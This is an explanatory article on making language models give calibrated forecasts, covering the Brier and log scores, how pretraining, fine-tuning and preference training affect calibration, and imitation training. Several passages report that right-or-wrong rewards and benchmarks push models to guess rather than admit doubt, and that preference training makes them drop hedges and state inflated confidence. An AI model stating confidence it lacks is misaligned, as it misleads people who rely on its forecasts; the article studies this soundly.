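# Training language models to give calibrated forecasts

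## What is a calibrated forecast, and how is one scored?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to continue text. Ask one whether a government will fall before June and it can reply with a probability, and since about 2022 researchers have been looking for ways to make such probabilities reliable. They take their questions and their scoring methods from judgmental forecasting, in which people weigh news, precedent and expert opinion to estimate the chance of an election result, a war, a new law or an inflation figure. (Time-series forecasting, where a statistical model extends a curve of past data, is a separate field.)

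A forecasting question needs a fixed rule and a fixed date for deciding the answer. One example in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) is whether representatives of Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire agreement before March 1, 2026. The forecast date is December 3, 2025, and the model sees summaries of news articles published up to then. In one, Donald Trump says that only a few points of disagreement remain, and in another, the Russian foreign minister calls talk of a deal premature. The question resolves to Yes if authorized representatives of both governments sign a written agreement by February 28 and official sources or major news outlets confirm it. Informal understandings and pauses declared by only one side do not count. At resolution, when the answer becomes known, the outcome is recorded as 1 for Yes or 0 for No.

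### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the model answers 10%. Neither a signature nor the lack of one would prove that number wrong, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. A single outcome is a very noisy check on a probability, so judging the model takes many forecasts. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10% will occur. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

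A forecaster can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters had put the chance of rain below 20%, and half the time when they had put it at 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wet days from dry ones, which is discrimination, but their high probabilities were far too high to be calibrated.

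A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the questions resolved to Yes. A forecaster who answered 28.5% to every question would be perfectly calibrated on that set, but would give a ceasefire the same probability as a routine vote. Weather forecasters call this a climatological forecast. An example is using the historical record of July 4 temperatures in Seattle as the forecast for that date every year. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no question means how close they are to 0 or 1. In their account, forecasts should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

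### The scores

Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. Sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on). In each bin take the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it:

ECE = Σ (forecasts in bin ÷ all forecasts) × |share that happened − average forecast|

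A calibration error of zero is a perfect score. The measured error depends partly on the choice of bins. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026), the error of one confidence measure rose from 0.034 to 0.050 on the same 842 answers when the number of bins increased from 10 to 15.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

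Two other scores respond to calibration and discrimination together. With p for the forecast and y for the outcome (1 or 0), they are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)

The Brier score and the log score are both averaged over all questions. Lower Brier scores and higher log scores are better, but the literature uses both sign conventions for scoring rules (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025), so it's worth checking which one a table uses. A single forecast's Brier score can't exceed 1, but its log score is minus infinity if it gives 0% to something that then happens. Turtel and colleagues therefore clip every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, which keeps the log score from falling below about −6.9.

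An invented example shows how the scores differ. Three forecasters answer the same 100 questions, of which 30 resolve to Yes. Forecaster A gives every question a 30% chance of Yes. Forecaster B gives 60% to 40 of the questions, of which 24 resolve to Yes, and 10% to the other 60, of which 6 do. Forecaster C splits the questions into the same two groups but gives 100% to the first and 0% to the second.

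| Forecaster | Says | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% always | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| B | 60% or 10% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 | −0.46 |
| C | 100% or 0% | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.22 | −∞ |

Calibration error cannot separate A from B, and AUC cannot separate B from C. The Brier score puts B first, and it puts C, who knows as much as B, slightly behind A, who knows only the average. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out why, by splitting the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for sorting, plus a term that depends only on how evenly the outcomes split. For B that gives 0 − 0.06 + 0.21, and for C it gives 0.07 − 0.06 + 0.21. (Textbooks call the sorting credit "resolution", which has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.)

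Language models have shown the same problem as C. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models on scientific hypotheses, half of them true. The models ranked the hypotheses better than chance but still scored poorly, mainly because their stated probabilities were too low.

Always stating the base rate, as A does, is harder to beat than it looks. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave several models the wording of questions from the betting site Polymarket, but no news. On roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, always stating the base rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and a small Qwen model scored 0.234, worse than always stating the base rate. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and could not search, so the result doesn't show what a current system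 can do. It does show why a Brier score should be reported with the base-rate score. On questions where only 5% of events happen, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475, so a score of 0.15, which is good in the table above, would be very poor. For the same reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only on exactly the same questions.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest report

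A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 0.7 chance and who may report any number p. With chance 0.7 the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)². With chance 0.3 it does not, and the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore 0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p²:

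- reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21
- reporting 0.5 costs 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25
- reporting 1.0 costs 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Hedging toward 50% and overstating confidence therefore both increase the expected error.

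Many reasonable-looking scores give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening would expect to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1.0, so this score would reward exaggeration. Brier designed the squared score to prevent this kind of gaming. He wrote that a forecaster who reports only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

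The log score is also strictly proper. In the same example, an honest forecast scores −0.61 on average and a forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69, while a forecast of 1.0 scores minus infinity if the event doesn't happen. Under any strictly proper rule, the honest forecast has the best expected score, but the penalty for other forecasts varies from rule to rule. This difference matters when the score is used as a training reward.

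A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to report their actual beliefs, but those beliefs may still be foolish. With a language model, it is also somewhat unclear where to look for the belief, and the answer depends on how the model was trained.

### How a language model is trained

In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes a large amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, which are its internal numbers, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. A model that has been through only this stage is called a base model. Its training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff and contains no information about later events.

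Developers then fine-tune the model on sample requests with good replies, written by people or other models. The model learns to reproduce the replies, so it answers a question where before it might have continued with more questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, but calibration error rose by 13.1%.

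In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For mathematics and factual questions, the score is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) observes that this reward treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, so it encourages guessing over admitting doubt. The three stages usually run in this order, but developers can skip one. Damani and colleagues, for example, began reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

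### Three ways to read out a probability

The oldest method uses the model's token probabilities. The prompt ends so that the next token should be "Yes" or "No", and the forecast is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of the two. If "Yes" gets 6% and "No" gets 54%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the forecast is 6 ÷ (6 + 54), or 10%. This method requires access to the model's output probabilities, which companies limit or withhold. In late 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek showed users only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, according to *Certain but not Probable?* (2025).

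The second method, which anyone can use, is to ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. If one reply in ten predicts a ceasefire, the forecast is again 10%. Ten samples give only a coarse scale. A more serious problem is that if the model puts the chance at 10% but always gives the more likely answer, it will answer No every time, and the forecast will be 0%.

The model can also write the number itself at the end of its reasoning, as in the forecasts that Turtel and colleagues score. This is convenient, and it is the only option for many commercial models, but models use the scale crudely. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested 23 open models in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* and found that they leaned toward multiples of five.

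The three readings can disagree. In 2023, Laird, who blogs about forecasting, described the oddest case, in which a model may write "90%" while assigning an 80% probability to writing that answer. The 80% is not a forecast of the event.

Experiments confirm the disagreement, though they used quiz questions with known answers, where the probability is the chance that the model's own answer is right. Terranova and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by the share of repeated samples, then written numbers. When they removed the answer options and let models reply freely, token probabilities lost their advantage. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, also found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than written numbers did (AUC of 0.62 to 0.80,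 against 0.51 to 0.68). Written confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep its answer than whether the answer was correct.

Damani and colleagues found that a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards settled on its answer while reasoning, so it gave the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 when it wrote them down. Those probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.72, but their calibration error was 0.36. The model's written confidence was about as badly calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

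The better way to read a model's confidence can also depend on the score. Ghosh and colleagues asked small Qwen models to choose one of five confidence labels, converted the labels to probabilities, and compared them with the agreement among ten sampled answers. The labels had about half the calibration error (0.033 against 0.068) because they stayed close to the base rate of 28%, much as forecaster A does. Sampling had twice the sorting credit and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several published comparisons that contradict one another, and shows that the preferred reading can change with the method of measurement even when the answers stay the same.

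Researchers have four main ways to get useful probabilities from a language model for real forecasts. They can use the base model without further training. They can use imitation training, which fine-tunes the model on forecasts written by experts or on a selection of forecasts from models. They can put expert answers in the prompt without changing the model's weights. Or they can use outcome training, in which the model makes forecasts and, once the questions resolve, is rewarded according to a measure such as the Brier score.

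## What does predicting text teach a model about the future?

Pretraining scores a language model's probabilities with a proper scoring rule, even though nobody asks the model for forecasts at that stage. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This is the log score with its sign reversed.

Suppose the training text contains thousands of sentences that begin "The motion of no confidence", and the next word is "failed" in 80% of them and "passed" in the other 20%. A model that gives "failed" a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. At 0.95 the average loss is 0.64, and at 0.5 it is 0.69. In general, if q is how often a token comes next and p is the model's probability for it, then

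average loss = −Σ q log p = −Σ q log q + Σ q log (q ÷ p)

The model can't change the first term, which measures how unpredictable the text is. The second term is zero only when p equals q for every token, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The log of a product is the sum of the logs, so the token losses in a document add up to the log score for the whole document.

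Base models are roughly calibrated in this sense. Anthropic researchers found this on multiple-choice questions in 2022, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave similar results in 2023. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested newer models on MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The six base models had an average calibration error of 0.06.

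The 80% in the example is a share of sentences, though. The share of no-confidence motions that fail could be quite different.

### Text probability and event probability

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the chance that a document with a given beginning goes on to report that an event happened, whereas a forecaster needs the chance that the event happens.

One reason for the gap is that authors make mistakes, and a good text predictor reproduces them. If columnists who write "90% certain" are right 70% of the time, the model with the lowest loss will write "90%" as often as they do. One commenter on dynomight's blog post *Are language models good at making predictions?* (2023) argued that if a model continues a news story many times, the share of continuations in which an event happens should be calibrated, as long as the endings in the training text are representative. But a written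 probability would be calibrated only if the people who wrote such numbers were. Another commenter added that if people round their probabilities to the nearest 10%, the model will too.

The MMLU experiment supports this argument. The same six base models also wrote a percentage for each answer option, and these percentages had an average calibration error of 0.39, more than six times the error of the letter probabilities. Pretraining had produced fairly reliable probabilities over answers, but the numbers the models wrote down were poorly calibrated.

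Selective reporting also makes an event's probability in text differ from its probability in the world. People rarely write down what everyone takes for granted. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives the example of breathing, which happens constantly but seldom appears in text. News has the same bias toward the unusual. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) points out that plane crashes get far more coverage than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common.

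An invented case shows how large the effect can be. A parliament considers 100 bills and passes 5. Newspapers report on all 5, and on 10 of the 95 that fail. One third of the bills in the news passed, so a model that is perfectly calibrated about news reports gives a bill a 33% chance when the true figure is 5%. The general rule is

odds in the text = odds in the world × (share of successes reported ÷ share of failures reported)

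Here the odds in the world are 5 to 95 and the ratio of reporting rates is 9.5, so the odds in the text are 5 to 10.

The evidence is mixed on how much of this bias survives in large models. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that models separated impossible events from possible ones better than unlikely events from likely ones, and suggested over-reporting of unlikely events as a possible cause. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022), Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues asked models for the typical colors of objects, a much easier case than wars or elections, and concluded that very large models can overcome some kinds of reporting bias. This is plausible because a large model can also learn from the occasional sentence that states the base rate outright ("most bills die in committee").

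Forecasting tests show a bias in the expected direction. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), 29.2% of the questions resolved to Yes, and all five combinations of models overestimated the probability of Yes. Selective reporting could explain this, but so could later tuning or the wording of the questions, and the experiment didn't separate these possible causes.

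Another problem is that much of what people write about an event dates from before its outcome is known. An article from March about a June election records what people expected in March. Those expectations may be useful, because they often contain good information, but the model needs to work from the right date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 base models prompts of the form "In 2019 there" and recorded whether the next verb was in the past, present or future tense. On average, the year at which the models switched from the past tense was within about ten months of their knowledge cutoff. But when the researchers had base versions of the OLMo2 model complete phrases like "The year is", the average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, although the training data ran to December 2023.

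A base model that gets an undated forecasting question may continue it as if the year were 2014. Putting a date in the prompt helps only partly. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the date successfully changed the year models stated for 94.6% of target years, but changed the year implied by their verb tenses for only 1.7%.

The probability a model gives a sentence depends on the sentence's wording as well as its meaning. If "The government fell in May" gets a higher probability than "The government survived", that may simply be because it is a more common phrase. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, some models trained mostly on recent writing did worse than random guessing on tasks such as filling a gap in a historical text. The authentic answers were in an old-fashioned style, so the models gave higher probabilities to wrong answers that sounded modern.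 Reading only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to a question avoids most of this problem.

### Why base models can be calibrated about their answers

Calibration over tokens doesn't obviously lead to calibration over answers. A model may reply "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token probability covers all three. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how token calibration could lead to answer calibration.

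Researchers sample 50 replies to each question and group them by meaning, usually with another language model. The largest group gives the model's answer, and that group's share of the replies is the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 replies mean Paris, the model is 70% confident in Paris.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple correction. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. Whenever its confidence is 70%, the correction would reduce the probability of every wording of the leading answer until they total 60%, and scale up the probabilities of all other replies to total 40%. This would lower log loss by about 0.023 per question. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no correction of this type would reduce its loss.

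The argument then needs the assumption that pretraining has already made any correction that would lower the loss and be easy for the model to learn. This assumption is plausible and fairly weak, since it doesn't require the model to be optimal overall. Earlier theorems support related but weaker claims.

A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris less likely it must adjust the probabilities of its first token. To do this, it must estimate internally, from the question alone, how its replies would divide among the possible meanings, but it does not need to know which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the correction is easy for a model with access to these estimates throughout its reply, in the sense that it requires only a small additional computation. They don't prove that training would find that computation, so the full explanation is a conjecture, which they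 test by experiment.

Pretraining uses the log score, so base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning may break this calibration because it no longer trains on the log score. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, may also break it. On a hard arithmetic problem, for example, the model usually can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the steps.

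The experiments consisted of more than 650 evaluations of models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and from Google, in base and instruction-tuned versions, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion weights. The questions came from four datasets: school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and facts chosen to be difficult for earlier OpenAI models (SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with chain-of-thought, and each prompt included five worked examples in the same style.

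| Model and answer style | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Nearly all well calibrated, on all four sets |
| Base, chain-of-thought | Underconfident on both mathematics sets |
| Instruction-tuned, any style | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Instruction-tuned, chain-of-thought | Underconfident on school arithmetic, overconfident on competition mathematics |

Model size made little difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Even those with under a billion weights were well calibrated, although they got far fewer questions right. Earlier studies had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured it using token probabilities on multiple-choice questions.

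Base models that reason are underconfident because many of their attempts fail even when their most common answer is right. On school arithmetic, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts went wrong in different ways, so its share of the samples was well below 100%.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the central condition more directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen base models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. The models for which this worked well were also better calibrated. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, though it comes from one model family and one set of questions.

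The exception for reasoning matters a lot for forecasting, because forecasting systems usually have the model weigh evidence in writing before it gives a probability. The theory then no longer predicts that the model will be calibrated.

### From trivia to events after the cutoff

The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where much of what people write is wrong. The same problem could arise on forecasting questions when most commentators expected the wrong outcome.

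Pretraining can correct a model's errors only where the training data contains relevant text. The answer to a trivia question appears in that data, often many times, so a model that is too confident about such questions has a higher loss. The data contains no reports of events after the cutoff, so errors about those events never affect the loss. Any calibration about them has to carry over from how the model treats older events.

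Pretraining gives the model little practice at forecasting those older events. Developers normally mix documents from different years, so by the time a model processes an article from March 2019 about a coming election, it may already have processed reports of the result. If it has, recalling the result lowers the loss more than weighing the polls would. The model does get some practice, because many small events appear in only one document, but nothing in the procedure prevents it from seeing an outcome before it processes documents written earlier.

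A model's calibration also varies by subject. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), two instruction-tuned models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had lower calibration error on trivia than on logic problems. Claude's calibration error on logic rose from 0.34 before it solved the problems to 0.47 afterward. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have also found in people. Good calibration on a trivia set may therefore partly reflect how hard the questions are.

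The obvious way to find out what predicting text teaches a model about the future would be to give a base model many forecasting questions that resolved after its training cutoff and check its Yes and No probabilities against the outcomes. Few such tests exist, and the closest substitutes don't answer the question.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a base model with 13 billion weights only on English text from before 1931. They then measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The probabilities fell for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This tests a base model on the future, but it measures the probability of text. A sentence about a satellite launch may be improbable because of the event or because of the vocabulary, and calibration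 can't be calculated without matching descriptions of things that didn't happen. Some later text also got into the training data, and the model had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany.

*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) used token probabilities to forecast real events, and the researchers checked the forecasts about 240 days later. The Brier score was 0.186, about 19% better than GPT-4o's score without the method. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The method also used GPT-4o, an instruction-tuned model, so the result shows that token probabilities can contain useful information about future events even after tuning. A base model might do better or worse.

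Newer models seem to know little about the near future without access to news. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two models trained to give calibrated probabilities, on 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. Without search, the best model scored 55 on a scale where a constant forecast scores 50. This suggests that knowledge from pretraining does little to help models tell which current questions will resolve yes. A model with little information can still be well calibrated if its forecasts stay near the base rate.

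One problem with sampling whole stories about the future and counting their endings, as the commenter suggested, is that base models become less stable as they write. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how uncertain models were about each token of their own writing with their loss on human text. For a calibrated model the two should be equal. In base models, the uncertainty was too high and grew with the length of the passage, because each odd word became part of the context for the next one. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary prose. At the rate of improvement the researchers estimated, reducing the error tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. A long invented news story may therefore drift away from the situation it started with, and its ending would be weak evidence about the real outcome. Short answers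 avoid the drift but give the model no room to reason.

### What happens when developers turn the model into an assistant

Few people use base models directly. Developers tune them to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and this usually damages whatever calibration pretraining produced.

The MMLU experiment measured the effect of the tuning separately from that of the chat format, the hidden markers that divide a conversation into turns. With the same plain prompt, average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the tuned versions. Adding the chat format raised the tuned versions' error to 0.22. The increase varied widely by model. Error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for the largest Llama model and from 0.06 to 0.42 for the smallest Gemma model.

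Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one Mistral lineage: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example replies, and a version that had also gone through preference training, which teaches a model to produce replies that raters prefer. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples still uses the log score and preference training doesn't. But Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that fine-tuning several Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on example replies alone made their calibration on MMLU clearly worse.

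The two results may be compatible. The log score rewards calibration on the text that a model trains on, and example conversations don't look much like exam questions. Huang and colleagues similarly attribute the damage to a failure to carry over to unfamiliar data. Nakkiran and colleagues also measured calibration differently, by grouping sampled sentences, while Huang and colleagues used multiple-choice answers. It seems likely that fine-tuning on examples can harm calibration by itself and that preference training often makes it worse. Huang and colleagues reduced the harm with label smoothing, which trains the model to give each token in the example slightly less than 100% probability and spread the rest over the vocabulary. This helped a Llama model with 8 billion weights much more than smaller ones.

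Preference training would distort probabilities even if the raters were always right. In the usual method, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce replies with high predicted reward. A penalty of strength β keeps it from moving too far from where it started. The ideal result of this training is

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ β)

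Suppose a model assigns perfectly calibrated probabilities of 60% and 40% to two answers. Raters sensibly prefer the likelier answer, and the reward model scores it one point higher. With β at 0.5, training raises the odds of that answer from 1.5 to about 11, so the model now gives it a probability of 92%, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Xiao and colleagues (2025), who call this concentration on a few answers "preference collapse".

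In practice, raters' scores also depend on how confident an answer sounds. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews the evidence. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that reward models scored plain statements higher than emphatic ones and gave negative scores to statements with hedges such as "I think". Leng and colleagues (2025) found a bias toward high stated certainty, whether or not the answer was correct. A model that learns from such rewards will drop its hedges, even though they carry most of the information in a forecast.

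The conversational role also contributes to overconfidence. In another part of the MMLU study, the researchers showed tuned models a question with an answer, presented as either the model's own reply or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to reduce overconfidence without further training.

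Some of the overconfidence may come from how models state their confidence rather than from what they have learned about the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated written confidence to a small set of internal components that respond similarly to right and wrong answers. Adjusting ten of these components improved calibration considerably. If this holds more widely, a tuned model may still contain better probabilities than those it writes.

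However, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that preference training made token probabilities worse calibrated but written numbers better calibrated, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*. In the newer MMLU results, the average error of written percentages instead rose from 0.39 in base models to 0.61 in tuned models with the chat format. The models, questions and prompts differ between the two sets of results, so tuning may not always affect written probabilities in the same way.

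Almost all of these experiments use questions with known answers. In a rare early test on events, Dynomight's post gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold and had it write a probability for each. Events it gave a 20% chance happened 35–40% of the time, and events it gave an 80% chance happened only 60–75% of the time. GPT-4 was overconfident, as the other experiments would suggest. However, many of the questions were jokes or private matters ("Will I make it to a NYC airport by 2pm"), and the post had no base model for comparison, so it can't show that tuning caused the overconfidence.

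Developers have had little reason to fix any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, relay an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A blind guess on a question with four options earns 0.25 points on average, so training a model for high scores also trains it to guess. Right-or-wrong rewards in reinforcement learning create the same incentive. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None reported calibration, though each listed results on dozens of benchmarks.

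## Can a model learn to forecast by imitating expert writing?

Imitation training uses the same kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to answer requests, but the example replies are forecasts. A developer collects past questions, adds the news available on the forecast date, and pairs each question with a reply in which an expert weighs the evidence and gives a probability. The developer then trains the model to reproduce these replies, using the same loss as in pretraining.

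The imitation loss doesn't include the outcome of the event, so the model learns the expert's mistakes too. The loss also doesn't depend on how far the model's number is from the expert's. When the expert wrote "70%", a model that put most of its probability on "69%" gets the same loss as one that put most of it on "10%", if both gave "70%" the same probability. Only one or two tokens in a 300-token reply state the forecast, so most of the training teaches the model how experts write.

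### What to imitate

The most complete thing a model can learn to imitate is an expert's whole reasoning, but examples are scarce. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, note that most human forecasts come with little or no explanation. Imitating human reasoning may also teach a model less than hoped. According to *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), human solutions to reasoning tasks are often shorter than a model's own or written in a different style, so fine-tuning on them can lead to superficial imitation or memorization, especially in small models.

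A developer can instead drop the reasoning and use only the crowd forecast, the combined probability from many forecasters or from a prediction market. Forecasting platforms publish one for nearly every question, including unresolved ones.

The model can also imitate its own forecasts. It writes many forecasts for each past question, and the developer trains it only on those that scored well against the outcome. Nobody has to write rationales, and the reasoning is already in the model's own style. This is no longer pure imitation, because the developer uses the outcomes to choose the training examples.

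### When experts know something the model doesn't

Suppose experts with friends in the ministries forecast whether various ministers will resign. They give a 95% chance on half of the questions and 5% on the rest, and the ministers resign at those rates, so the experts' expected Brier score is 0.0475. The model sees only the question and the public news, which look the same in both halves.

In the training examples, "95%" and "5%" each appear half the time, so the loss is lowest when the model gives each of them a probability of one half. It gives "50%" almost no probability, because no expert ever wrote it. Asked for a forecast, the model writes 95% or 5% at random. Half of the ministers resign, so the expected loss is

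0.5 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.5 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.4525

and by symmetry it is the same when the model writes 5%. Always saying 50% would cost 0.25. The model is perfectly calibrated about what an expert would write, but its 95% forecasts come true only half the time.

Averaging many replies repairs this. Each reply is 0.45 away from 0.5, which adds 0.45² = 0.2025 to the loss, and averaging n independent replies divides that extra loss by n:

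expected loss = 0.25 + 0.2025 ÷ n

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.0475 |
| One reply from the model | 0.4525 |
| Average of 2 replies | 0.351 |
| Average of 10 replies | 0.270 |
| Average of 100 replies | 0.252 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |

The average approaches 0.5, which is the best possible forecast without the experts' information.

The samples have to be complete replies. A model trained on full rationales may invent a claim that officials expect the minister to leave office, after which "95%" is almost certain to follow. Repeatedly sampling only the final number from that rationale would give 95% nearly every time. Taking only the most likely reply doesn't work either. If the experts said 95% on 55% of the questions, the most likely reply would always be 95%, with an expected loss of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the average reply of 54.5%.

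The problem comes from treating the forecast as text. If the model instead outputs a number and is trained on squared error, its best output is the average of the experts' numbers, which is 0.5 in the original example.

Research on factual questions suggests that the made-up officials are a real risk. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google base model on trivia with varying shares of unknown facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than familiar ones, and as it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion. When every training example was unknown, the model correctly answered 95.6% of questions about the facts it had known best if training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the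 data. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm.

According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was trained to give on unfamiliar examples. If this holds for forecasts, a model trained on confident forecasts by experts whose evidence it can't see will learn to sound confident when it has no evidence. Both results concern fixed facts, so they support the ministry example only indirectly. They suggest giving the model whatever the expert had read, or leaving out examples where the expert relied on private information.

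### Stronger models as the experts

Recent experiments that fine-tune a model on human forecasters' rationales are hard to find. Researchers now tend to use rationales from a stronger model, which are cheap to generate and can draw on the same articles given to the model being trained.

*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used Grok-3-Mini as the teacher for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The teacher answered 10,000 questions based on *Guardian* articles from early 2025, after its reported knowledge cutoff of June 2024. Each prompt contained zero to ten news articles, so that the student would learn to reason with any amount of evidence. The teacher's rationales cost $15 in total. Training on outcomes afterward raised the student's accuracy beyond what imitation alone had achieved.

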